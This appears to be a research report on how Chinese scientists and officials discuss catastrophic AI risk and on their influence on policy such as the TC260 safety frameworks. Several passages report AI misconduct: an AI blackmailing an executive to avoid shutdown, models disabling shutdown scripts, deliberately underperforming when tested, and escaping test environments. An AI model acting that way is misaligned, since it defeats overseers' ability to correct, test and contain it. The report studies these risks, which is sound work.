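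Some Americans who worry about AI were also wary of China. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Axios that the US government must negotiate "from a position of strength" (*Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, 2026).

On 11 May, Sanders cited the panel in his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, which asked President Trump and President Xi to let scientists develop red lines and to move towards a treaty banning superintelligence. In September he announced a bill for a permanent ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* named Hinton, Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra as speakers at a private briefing for senators that month, but no one from China.

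### What a wider comparison found

In a 2024 study, Wasil and Durgin compared public statements from China and the United States. They searched in Chinese for terms such as "AGI", "existential risk" and "alignment", and prioritized officials and academics who advise them. For the United States, they looked mainly at policymakers and testimony to government bodies. Experts in both countries worried about AGI, intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control. Chinese texts also included concerns about AI producing content that breaks the Communist Party's limits on speech, and Chinese policy put more weight on giving every country access to the technology.

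Wasil and Durgin found agreement partly because they looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or security threats. They describe their selection as subjective and limited to public sources, and warn that opinion can change quickly.

The lists also draw on different kinds of sources. Three of the five American quotations about safety come from members of Congress, and a fourth from Bengio, who works in Canada. None of the seven Chinese quotations comes from a named politician, and three come from the standards committee TC260. The first Chinese quotation is from the 2021 paper that Gao Wen co-wrote, which Carnegie Endowment (2024) treats as an early sign of concern among China's scientific elite. Gao now opposes slowing AI down, so we cannot infer from a quotation how much weight its author gives to the danger.

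More recent evidence of agreement comes from tests. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to what his company had found. Similar test results from two laboratories are better evidence of a shared problem than two professors using the same phrase. Carnegie concludes that recognition of the most extreme risks is "no longer one-sided".

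Brian Tse of Concordia AI also stresses the overlap. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast with Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng, presents China's government and AI community as well aware of the risks. In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, he discussed cooperating through shared red lines and risk management frameworks, and also China's emphasis on building AI into its economy. Roughly, he sees similar risks but different priorities. Tse's organisation works to connect Chinese and foreign experts, so he has a reason to look for common ground, but the Shanghai results support his view.

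CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) draws a sharper contrast between an American debate about whether AI could threaten humanity and Chinese policymakers who largely see AI as powerful but governable. But this compares policymakers in one country with a public debate in the other. Bessent did not discuss extinction in his post either.

### Giving odds

None of the four Chinese scientists seems to have publicly estimated the chance of extinction. Some Western scientists do so readily, though they are often estimating different things. Hinton gives 10–20%, but Krueger told the panel that Hinton personally thinks the chance is about 50% and lowers it out of respect for other experts.

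Tegmark and Krueger's estimates were conditional on governments doing little or nothing. Someone who thinks catastrophe has a 50% chance if governments do nothing and a 5% chance if they act, and that governments have a 40% chance of acting, would put the overall chance at 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5%, or 32%. That person could truthfully answer either 50% or 32%, so a journalist comparing the answer with Hinton's would need to know whether it was conditional.

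Krueger also said that most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. That overstates the results of the best-known survey, which the American project AI Impacts conducted with 2,778 researchers in 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them put the chance that high, depending on how the question was worded.

Declining to give a number for the risk doesn't imply a milder view. Zeng gave none and wants to stop superintelligence, while Hinton, whose estimate is famous, in 2023 called stopping AI development naive. Bengio's warning that "we are playing with fire," which Sanders read out, contains no number either. Anyone who supports a prohibition must think the danger is large enough to outweigh the drawbacks, even if they don't put a figure on it.

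### Regulators, companies and the United Nations

All four panellists wanted rules, but the Western speakers were much harsher about their own authorities. Krueger called the lack of a serious conversation in the US Senate "really appalling". Tegmark said an inspector who found 17 rats in a sandwich shop could close it, but could do nothing if the owner sold superintelligence instead. Xue said China's multi-layered system of rules had "weaknesses and problems here and there" but had supported AI development in a balanced way. Zeng praised a recent measure by ten ministries to protect children from AI that imitates close human relationships.

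Limits on public speech in China may explain part of this difference. Chinese scientists also have less cause to complain about missing rules, because China already requires tests before a model's public release. Sanders's questions added to the contrast. He asked Xue what China was doing to regulate AI, but he invited Tegmark to criticize companies by asking what he would say to those that opposed child protection laws.

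Zeng criticised companies, saying they wanted people to believe that current AI really understands. He also hoped that nobody would build "super evil AI" for the sake of a tech empire. On the panel he named no company or country, though in 2023 he had complained in a Chinese newspaper about the rush into large models.

Xue and Tegmark differ on how regulators should treat companies. Xue's agile governance relies on the government and companies working together. He told the panel that China had started with general principles, moved on to laws on data and cybersecurity, and then added rules for particular technologies, such as generative AI. Tegmark wants to put the burden on companies to prove that a product meets safety standards before they sell it, but nobody has yet written such standards for superintelligence. Xue's method can produce rules faster, but it depends on what companies choose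 to reveal.

In an editorial, The Washington Post objected that the two Chinese academics wanted to involve the United Nations. Xue mentioned the UN's scientific panel and dialogue on AI, but only among the efforts he found inadequate. Tegmark and Krueger did not mention the UN. Tegmark relied on rival governments' shared interest in not losing control, just as Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted to avoid nuclear war even though they didn't trust each other.

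These preferences resemble official policy in each country. Wasil and Durgin quote a Chinese government initiative that supports an AI institution within the UN framework, and an American bill that sought cooperation among "like-minded countries". But Bengio, Russell and other Western scientists have joined Chinese colleagues in asking for international bodies to oversee AI, so the difference is smaller among scientists than among governments.

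### The race, and who gets the technology

Xue told the panel that the first thing that needed to change was the story of a race between the United States and China. His reasons were that disruptive innovation could overturn today's ranking of companies, as it has in other industries, and that the contest that matters is a global one to build the best model that is also safe and reliable.

The first reason shows that other countries might win, but not that nobody is racing. Chinese executives publicly estimate their chances of overtaking OpenAI, so they seem to think they are in a competition. Tsinghua CISS describes the two countries' competition in AI as "intense". Xue himself acknowledged a geopolitical rivalry, so he seems to be arguing about what the countries should compete over. Tegmark accepts that a race to superintelligence is under way but argues that winning it would be worthless.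 His argument gives governments a stronger reason to stop, but only if they believe that the winner could not control what it built.

Xue wants to keep some areas, which he calls "safe zones", out of the rivalry. Scientists from both countries could develop safety standards and technology there, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". His institute's account also includes mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risk, which would require the two governments to exchange more information than he described on the panel.

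He also wanted the two countries to help poorer ones. He said it would be "frightening" if a few countries and companies had the most powerful tools and the rest had nothing. His view is close to Chinese government policy, which calls for every country to share in AI's benefits. The Western panellists also worried about concentrated power, but mostly within countries. Krueger said nobody had a plan for integrating AI into society that wouldn't endanger everyone except the people who run the companies.

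Sharing AI can conflict with safety. Open-weight models are the cheapest way to spread the technology, but Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the London statement asking developers to delay releasing dangerous ones. A partial solution is to let people in poorer countries use a powerful model on its maker's computers, where the maker can still withdraw access. But those users would depend on a foreign company or government, which is part of what Xue wants to avoid.

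### AI's character, its limits and a halt

Zeng's wish for a moral superintelligence has a parallel in the West. Hinton suggested in August 2025 that developers give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even when it was far more intelligent than they are, and Zeng's group also takes maternal care as a model. Russell wants machines that remain uncertain about what people want, which would give them a reason to accept correction. Among Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang have mostly supported red lines, tests and audits. Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

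Tegmark and Zeng disagreed about what causes AI systems to behave badly. Tegmark described an experiment in which an AI system blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. He explained it using the researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that a sufficiently intelligent system with almost any goal will resist being switched off, because it could not achieve that goal once off. Zeng replied that such behaviour comes from human data. If Tegmark is right, limits on what systems can do matter more than the examples people set, though both causes could operate at once.

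The scientists do not divide by country over whether to call for a halt either. Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Zeng signed the 2023 pause letter, and Hinton did not. Most of the eight supported the 2025 prohibition on superintelligence. Zeng told the panel he was not against powerful AI, and Tegmark also wants powerful AI that can cure cancer, provided it is narrow and controllable. On this question Zeng is closer to Tegmark than to Xue, who preferred monitoring to a slowdown at the Hong Kong forum in December.

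### Fudan's report on superintelligence

Less famous Chinese scholars complicate the comparison further. Writing from Fudan University in Shanghai for a World AI Conference forum, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) regard artificial superintelligence (ASI) as an existential risk in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*. They argue that nobody can reasonably estimate the probability of this risk, because it grows out of continuing contact between people and AI and changes the people involved. They borrow this idea from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who says people live inside shared "spheres", from the bond between mother and child to whole nations.

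The Fudan authors' main example is an American man who became attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in 2025 and killed himself two months later. Tegmark had told the Capitol Hill panel about a similar death to argue for safety standards, but the Fudan authors use theirs to argue that risk is incalculable. That doesn't follow, because researchers could compare suicide rates among heavy users and similar people who don't use chatbots, the way they study the side effects of medicines. The case is also weak evidence about superintelligence, since it involved an ordinary chatbot.

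They think that classifying risks with red and yellow lines, as Concordia AI does, will stop working once AI reaches or exceeds human level. They instead propose "intelligent contracts" between people and AI, and an "Ethicist AI" built around those contracts. Software would watch for ethical conflicts, suspend any it could not settle, and pass them to people for a decision. This proposal is closer to Zeng's symbiosis than to Bengio's Scientist AI, which they discuss as an influential technical proposal.

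A contract protects the weaker party only if someone can enforce it. The Fudan researchers recognise that a state may withdraw from an agreement it made out of necessity once it is strong enough, and they want a contract with a more positive basis. But a superintelligence could also ignore the suspension of a conflict, and they would need to explain what would make it wait for people to decide.

They differ from the better-known scientists on two other subjects. They group value alignment with privacy as a problem that engineers can solve without obstructing innovation much, whereas Krueger told the panel that nobody knows how to align systems reliably. They also list the digital divide among the issues that constrain innovation, while Xue presents closing the AI divide as a shared interest of China and the United States. They state that the ultimate purpose of their examination of AI ethics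 is to build a country strong in science and technology, an aim that Hinton and Bengio would be unlikely to put at the centre of a warning about extinction.

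## What Chinese scientists can say in public about catastrophic risk

The Fudan researchers wrote that their work on AI ethics should ultimately help build a country strong in science and technology. They may believe this, or they may have written it to make an unusual subject easier to publish. We can't tell which from the text alone. Most public statements in China raise the same problem, because the speaker has to consider what officials will tolerate as well as what is true.

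### How to read a public statement

Experts who understand the Chinese system rarely contradict a position the Communist Party has settled on. Sometimes a prominent person repeats a message on instructions, whatever they privately think. But Logogram argues that when the leadership has left a question open, what an expert chooses to say is some indication of what they think. So we need to know whether the party already had a position when the expert spoke.

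President Xi said in July 2026 that "we should ensure that AI is always under human control" (Mint, *China also thinks AI could kill us*, 2026). Any professor can now safely say the same, so doing so reveals little about the professor's own views. Zeng Yi's argument for slowing down AI development is much more informative, because no Chinese leader has made it.

Translation can also mislead, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security" and a translator has to pick one. When Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for stronger AI *anquan* in September 2026, he was worried partly about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos attacking China's infrastructure, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Zeng uses the same word when he discusses extinction. Counting how often Chinese officials mention "AI safety" would therefore exaggerate their concern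 about loss of control.

Many statements also contain official phrases. In the People's Daily interview, Zeng praised China's Global AI Governance Initiative and its call for "a community with a shared future for humanity" before concluding that it was better to slow down. These phrases signal loyalty and may have made the rest easier to print. China Daily added a note that the views were not necessarily its own, but newspapers in many countries attach such notes to opinion pieces, so the note is not a sign of disapproval.

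### What they have been free to say

Chinese scientists can publicly discuss the risk that AI could cause human extinction. On 4 July 2026 Zeng told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing people and driving them extinct had always existed, because nobody had yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. He added that people should never let AI make their decisions. Guancha, a Chinese news site known for nationalist commentary, published his remarks as an exclusive and put the extinction risk in its headline.

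In September 2025 China's internet regulator added "preventing loss of control" to the principles in its AI safety framework. An expert commentary later published on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against risks to "human survival and development", The Straits Times reports.

Thomas Mahnken, of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments in Washington, told Congress in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about AI's risks in China. Logogram quotes him to show how little of the Chinese discussion reaches people who do not read Chinese. Most of Logogram's sources are in Chinese and on local platforms, and many are speeches given only to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad.

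These examples show that officials and editors tolerate such warnings, but they don't show agreement. People's Daily can print a scientist's argument for caution without committing the party to anything, and its readers will understand that an interview is not party policy.

### What state media attacked in September 2026

In September 2026, state media covered extinction warnings and calls for a slowdown within the same week but treated them very differently. On 10 September, Guangming Online carried a Global Times story headlined "Doomsday Warning" about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The translator David Cowhig (2026) gives the opening of the story in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. It plainly summarizes an American news report without attacking the researchers, and includes their qualification that the danger was not imminent.

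Two days later, Dario Amodei published his essay asking for a slowdown and tighter curbs on China. The Global Times then called his proposal a "Cold War playbook" for shutting China out of AI. It also warned that excluding China would increase the risk of loss of control worldwide, according to CNA.

On 14 September, China Daily described the American appeals as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering". The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reports that a Chinese standards body published an updated safety framework the same day. The framework warned that AI was tending towards recursive self-improvement, which was Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down. On 15 September Guo took a milder tone, saying that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent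 AI from "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports.

Yet China Daily had printed Zeng's case for slowing down in February. The two positions can be reconciled, because Zeng was not asking China to accept a permanent American lead. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst, says on the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. If she is right, a Chinese scientist can say that AI could kill everyone, and even that the world should slow down, but would take a risk by saying that China should slow down while America keeps its lead.

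The Guangming story is only weak evidence of official tolerance, since a report that American researchers fear their own company's products does Beijing no harm. Zeng's interview is stronger evidence, because a reader could apply his remark about the duties of countries with advanced AI to China.

The Global Times chose Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications commentator, and Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, to rebut Amodei, according to Asianet Newsable's *China slams Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI as 'hostile' & 'groundless'*. A rebuttal from Andrew Yao or Zeng would have been far more persuasive abroad, because both had signed warnings. Perhaps nobody asked them, or they declined. Either way, the state did not publicly enlist the most prominent Chinese scientists who had warned about AI, though it had an obvious reason to.

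### What they leave alone

The scientists seem to have said almost nothing in public about some subjects that bear directly on catastrophe, including the Chinese army's use of AI. Chinese diplomats do discuss military AI, and in September Sun Lei, China's deputy representative to the United Nations, urged governments to approach it cautiously. But he was addressing all governments, and a scientist who named a Chinese weapons programme would be taking a much greater risk.

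Chinese scientists also have little room to discuss the Communist Party's own control of AI in public. Chinese rules make companies censor their chatbots to repeat the party's positions, and Mint notes that Chen's article counted threats to party rule among the risks of AI. A scientist who asked whether a government might use advanced AI to make its power permanent would be questioning party rule. Xue Lan and DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu both worry about concentrated power, but they mean power in the hands of a few companies or countries. The same limit probably explains why Chinese scientists' warnings about AI surveillance rarely mention China's.

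Specific accidents may be harder to discuss than general dangers. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that a 2025 regulation requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The developer Z.ai took down its public list of software weaknesses its model had found and said future findings would appear in state databases. An engineer at a Chinese company can therefore say that AI agents could escape, but might get into trouble for describing one that did. American law does not require public disclosure either, but OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily disclosed several incidents.

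How much we can learn from a scientist's silence about AI risk depends on how likely a worried scientist would be to speak. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a particular scientist fears extinction from AI. If a worried scientist would have an 80% chance of saying so within a year, a year of silence should lower our estimate to about 17%. If the chance of speaking were only 10%, we should lower it only to about 47%. When speaking about a subject could end a career, silence is therefore almost no evidence that a scientist isn't worried.

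Some scientists may also say little about catastrophic risk because it doesn't worry them. Many people in China find it almost unthinkable that the party could lose control of a technology, according to a New York Times report summarised by United Daily News. In that report, the writer Afra Wang asks how anyone could persuade such a powerful party that AI running on a computer is frightening. Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told Mint that the danger seemed distant because their models were still behind American ones.

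### The cost of speaking abroad

In May 2026, anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Chinese AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The Bloomberg report, carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, said prominent university researchers had faced restrictions for years. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that by September officials had also begun to require approval for the spouses and children of some executives. The industry ministry did not respond to questions about either change.

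New rules that took effect on 15 September also let the authorities stop anyone they consider a danger to "industrial or technological security" from leaving the country, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

The curbs seem meant to stop technology and talent from leaking to the United States. None of these reports describes a scientist who lost permission to travel because of a warning about AI. But officials who decide who may travel have some influence over what travellers say, even if they never mention it, because anyone who wants to attend future conferences has a reason to avoid embarrassing the government.

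The approvals also affect which Chinese scientists foreigners hear from. A state university professor who flew to Venice or London for an IDAIS meeting probably had permission to go. If officials refuse people whose views they dislike, the Chinese scientists at international meetings will agree with official policy more often than their colleagues at home do. Foreigners could then hear a slanted selection of Chinese opinion even if every speaker were honest.

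Scientists can also lose goodwill at home and face suspicion from both the Chinese and American governments for the same speech. Sarah Sun, who founded an AI safety community in Shanghai, said that American talk of keeping a lead over China makes warnings about AI look like a pretext for containment. After Amodei's essay, a Chinese scientist who endorsed slowing down might seem to endorse chip controls too. When Xue and Zeng spoke on Capitol Hill, critics in Washington treated them as representatives of an adversary.

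### Sincerity, reputation and messaging

People who doubt the warnings usually suspect that the scientists want to be associated with famous foreign colleagues, or that the government wants foreigners to think China is cautious. These motives and sincere concern lead to different predictions.

| Motive | When warnings should start | Where they should be strongest | What should accompany them |
|---|---|---|---|
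| Sincere concern | When the speaker sees a danger | Similar everywhere, within safe limits | Research, spending or personal cost |
| Reputation among foreign peers | After famous foreigners have spoken | International meetings and joint statements | Little work of the speaker's own |
| Messaging for foreign audiences | When the government sees a diplomatic use | In English | Official support, and nothing that officials dislike |

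The timing is evidence against the idea that these warnings are government messaging. Huang Tiejun and his co-authors wrote about catastrophe in 2021, and Zhang Bo spoke about losing control of machines in 2022, before the government had much use for either statement. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, found that concern grew first among elite scientists and only later gained some support among top policymakers. If officials had directed the warnings, we would expect the opposite order. The timing is weaker evidence in the cases of Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, who became prominent in this debate in 2023. They might have followed foreign colleagues, or ChatGPT might have changed their minds, as it changed many people's.

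The evidence from where scientists speak is more mixed. Logogram thinks the warnings are unlikely to be mainly for foreigners, because so many reached only Chinese listeners. This argument is strong for Huang, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, but Logogram chose those three partly because Western media had paid them less attention. It is weaker for scientists who often appear abroad. Zhang Ya-Qin, for example, asked for much less safety spending in China than in the statement he signed abroad. He may sincerely want more but ask for less where more is unrealistic, or he may be adjusting what he says to his audience.

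Zeng passes this test best. His warnings to People's Daily and Guancha were as severe as his warnings to American senators, and his research group has spent years on experiments that follow from those warnings. Zhou's laboratory pays for a lot of safety research. Huang has warned about AI for a decade, which suggests that he means it, but his academy has done little about it. Logogram thinks reputation is a more likely motive when a scientist's interest is recent and lacks substance, which may fit some people who have signed a joint statement and done nothing else.

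Government messaging explains the public warnings of institutions better than those of individual scientists. The clearest case is CnAISDA, whose main job, according to Singer and colleagues, is to represent China abroad. But if the government already finds Andrew Yao's views useful, it can give him a platform without telling him what to say. So evidence that officials benefit from a warning is not evidence that the speaker doesn't believe it.

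### Before and after September

If the attacks on American calls for a slowdown frightened Chinese scientists, those scientists should have become more guarded afterwards. Xue's statements allow the clearest comparison. In April he spoke on Capitol Hill of "great uncertainty" and did not say whether the warnings of extinction were exaggerated. At the Hong Kong forum in December he raised a more specific worry, that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross its limits. He also preferred monitoring to a slowdown, but this fits the flexible regulation he has favoured for years.

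Zeng's silence is harder to interpret. He signed the superintelligence statement in October 2025 and gave warnings in January, April and July 2026, roughly one every three months. He seems to have given no later warning that attracted wide attention. But a gap from mid-September to early December is about as long as his usual interval, so it would not be surprising even if nothing had changed. Gao Wen went from co-writing a paper about catastrophe to declaring development "paramount", but he did so over five years, and the change may have come long before September.

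Official language about AI's threat to human survival became stronger over the same period. In mid-November the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, jacquesthibs reports. Scientists can now say the same thing more safely, but their statements are less informative because they no longer go beyond what the party's own journal has printed.

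The article did not call for slowing down, and scientists may now have less freedom to do so. No prominent scientist at a mainland institution seems to have publicly supported Amodei's proposal. But few had called for a slowdown in the Chinese press before September either, so there is little to compare against. Another interview like Zeng's in People's Daily would be good evidence that scientists can still argue for a slowdown in China, especially if he applied the argument to Chinese companies by name.

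## How far the warnings have shaped Chinese policy

Chinese official documents now describe many of the dangers the scientists warned about. In September 2026 TC260, the standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), wrote that some AI models had reportedly refused orders to shut down. The scientists may have influenced the officials, but both groups may also have been reacting to the same events. Dates alone can't show whether the scientists had an influence, so the wording of the official texts and who helped write them also need to be examined.

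### What officials have written and said

TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The Straits Times reports that in the first version, TC260 could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. In 2025, TC260 added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. Sheehan and Singer (2025) note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that it also recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

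TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) still treats escape from human control as only a possibility, but it also describes things models have reportedly done already. Some rewrote or disabled their shutdown scripts, some noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, and others broke out of a test environment into real systems to get a better score. The last of these closely matches the intrusion into Hugging Face two months earlier.

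Leaders have spoken more vaguely. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian that "we cannot ignore increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology and ethical lapses", according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Li may have meant much less by "losing control" than Andrew Yao does. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. In general use, the term covers both machines that stop working as intended, such as a factory robot that swings its arm the wrong way, and people's inability to keep managing a machine.

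The table compares the official record with recent statements by the scientists. It draws mainly on The Straits Times and Singer and colleagues. It also uses The Standard for Li's speech and Thorbecke for the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi.

| Date | Official record | Recent statement by the scientists |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Science ministry's ethical norms call for AI to stay under human control | Paper on AGI security co-written by Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen |
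| July 2024 | Communist Party plenum sets the goal of a system to supervise AI safety | Beijing red lines, March 2024 |
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0: future AI might compete with humans for control | Andrew Yao's warning in Shanghai, July 2024 |
| April 2025 | Politburo session on AI warns of "unprecedented risks and challenges" | Venice statement, September 2024 |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 adds the principle of preventing loss of control | Shanghai statement on deception, July 2025 |
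| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents asks developers to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour | London statement on misuse, April 2026 |
| June 2026 | Li Qiang warns of losing control of technology | Zeng Yi and Xue Lan on Capitol Hill, April 2026 |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping says AI should "always remain under human control" | Zeng's warning of extinction at the World Peace Forum, July 2026 |
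| August 2026 | Foreign Ministry official says China is speeding up research on an AI law | Andrew Yao on loss of control at CnAISDA's workshop, July 2026 |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 reports that models have refused to shut down | The same |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on a channel for reporting AI incidents | Xue's call for "safe zones" of cooperation, April 2026 |

The dates in the table don't show that the warnings in the right-hand column caused the official texts in the middle one, because the scientists have issued warnings so often that almost any official text would follow one. From the extinction statement of May 2023 to Framework 3.0, about 90% of days fell within six months of a major international statement or paper signed by Chinese scientists. The Politburo session of April 2025, among the most important entries in the table, came in the longest gap between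 statements. The dates of the frameworks are even less informative, because TC260 publishes them during China's annual cybersecurity week regardless of other events.

The July 2024 plenum text is weaker evidence of the scientists' influence than it looks. The party listed AI safety alongside public safety problems such as pandemics but did not say which AI risks it meant. Its official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". In People's Daily, an official in Jiangsu province later called for research on whether general-purpose large models are safe and controllable. That is closer to the scientists' concern, but he was interpreting the text rather than writing it.

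### Who could have carried the ideas

The scientists' influence is clearest in the phrase "always under human control". Its earliest official version appeared in the 2021 ethical norms, which came from the science ministry's expert committee. Two of the scientists who warn about AI were on that committee, Xue as chair and Zeng as a member. TC260 ends its 2026 principle on loss of control with almost the same phrase, and Xi used it in Shanghai.

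The phrase is so general, however, that others could have come up with it independently, and the ministry may have asked for something like it. The committee also wrote it two years before Zeng signed the extinction statement. If the phrase did come from Xue and Zeng, it reached officials through committee work rather than public warnings.

Xi's speechwriters seem to have borrowed some of his other vocabulary from TC260. According to The Straits Times, he asked the authorities to watch the "intrinsic and derivative" risks of AI, which are categories in TC260's classification. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview that first ran on state television, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that the first framework focused on intrinsic risks and risks in use, and that the second gave more attention to derivative ones.

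Expert bodies also adopt phrases from the leadership. In April 2025, the Politburo called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response", and all three reappear in TC260's 2026 principle on loss of control. When TC260 repeats the leadership's language, we learn little about whether its experts were already worried.

TC260's concerns about loss of control may well have been home-grown, since it wrote in 2019, four years before the first IDAIS meeting, that autonomy might lead algorithms to improve themselves. Self-awareness, a detail of its 2024 scenario, also looks home-grown. It is not on the IDAIS list of red lines, but Chinese scientists, including Huang and Gao's group in 2021, had often treated it as a danger. It is also a staple of science fiction, so the resemblance suggests the scientists' influence but does not establish it.

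It is hard to say which scientists helped draft the frameworks. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of the latest version, lists the China Academy of Cyberspace Research, a CAC technical centre, and unnamed institutes and companies. For the 2025 version, Sheehan and Singer mention leading laboratories and universities as well as Alibaba and Huawei. Neither account names individuals. Companies were involved, so some of the firms with most to lose from strict rules helped shape the guidance.

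The best-documented briefing of China's leaders was Zheng Nanning's at the Politburo's session in April 2025, but his remarks are not public. Singer and colleagues suggest that the session is a sign that CnAISDA's experts "may be influencing" the leadership. It took place two months after CnAISDA's launch, which fits their suggestion, but those experts had already been advising the government for years. There seems to be no public record of Andrew Yao or Zeng briefing the Politburo on AI. Xue can advise the cabinet as a State Council counsellor, though outsiders rarely learn what counsellors recommend.

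### The companies' commitments

The scientists' influence on companies is easier to trace. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers from several countries promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. Its head, Zhang Peng, had signed the Beijing red lines two months earlier. 01.AI and MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments in 2025. 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, had heard the scientists present the red lines. A company that wanted foreign customers would have had its own reasons to sign, but the heads of two of the three firms had recently met the scientists.

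In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry group guided by the industry ministry, published a domestic set of commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The companies promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them and be more open about the models' abilities and limits.

Xue told the April 2026 panel that "we organized a set of Chinese AI companies" to sign an updated version of the commitments in Shanghai the previous July, according to Pekingnology. By "we" he probably meant CnAISDA, which reissued the commitments there. That makes him an organiser of the revision rather than the author of the original. The update puts slightly more weight on the most serious risks, as we would expect if Xue and his colleagues had influenced it.

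Nobody seems to report publicly on whether the companies keep these promises. China's testing academy, CAICT, could check them alongside its voluntary safety certificates, but a company would lose little by declining. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that Chinese companies had a poor record on the similar international pledge, which is a reason to doubt that they will keep these promises. The scientists' influence is easiest to see in this policy, but companies can ignore it with few consequences.

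### Other reasons for official concern

The Communist Party's desire to control what people see and do online explains China's binding AI rules better than the scientists' warnings do. Sheehan and Singer describe control of politically sensitive content as the main driver of those rules. They add that a system beyond human control would also be beyond the party's control. The party's concern for order therefore gives it a reason to want AI tightly controlled, whether or not it expects AI to cause extinction.

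Events in 2023 support this explanation. In May, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng signed the extinction statement. In July, regulators issued their final rules on generative AI, which were looser than the draft and called for equal emphasis on development and safety. According to Singer and colleagues, the government wanted growth after its COVID-19 lockdowns. The warnings evidently did not outweigh that goal.

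TC260's definition of a safety risk is also very broad. The intrinsic risks of AI in its 2026 framework include the danger that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off chips and software. The IDAIS statements that the scientists signed do not list American export controls as a danger. The government appears to use one word for several kinds of insecurity, including loss of control.

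Foreign incidents explain much of the newest policy language. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for vigilance against advanced models that escape test environments and attack outside production systems, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. She spoke a few weeks after OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion became public, and the framework followed two weeks after her remarks. But the intrusion happened in July, so it cannot explain Li Qiang's June warning or the May policy on agents. American laboratories had already reported deceptive behaviour in tests, and Zeng used the same research in his People's Daily interview. Officials and scientists may have been reading the same reports.

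Beijing also had diplomatic reasons to talk about safety. TC260 wrote the first version of its framework to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals for other countries, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). All three versions came with English texts, and Thorbecke thinks TC260 aimed the latest at Western readers. In March 2025 China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, compared AI to Pandora's box while calling for cooperation with the United States.

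Sheehan and Singer nevertheless judge that the 2025 framework was mainly for domestic use, and their evidence is good. TC260 published it at a Chinese cybersecurity event, not at the UN General Assembly the following week, where China promoted a different AI initiative. TC260 also did standards work that would be unnecessary for a document meant only to impress foreigners. It began turning the first framework into standards within four months, and ten days after publishing the second it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks.

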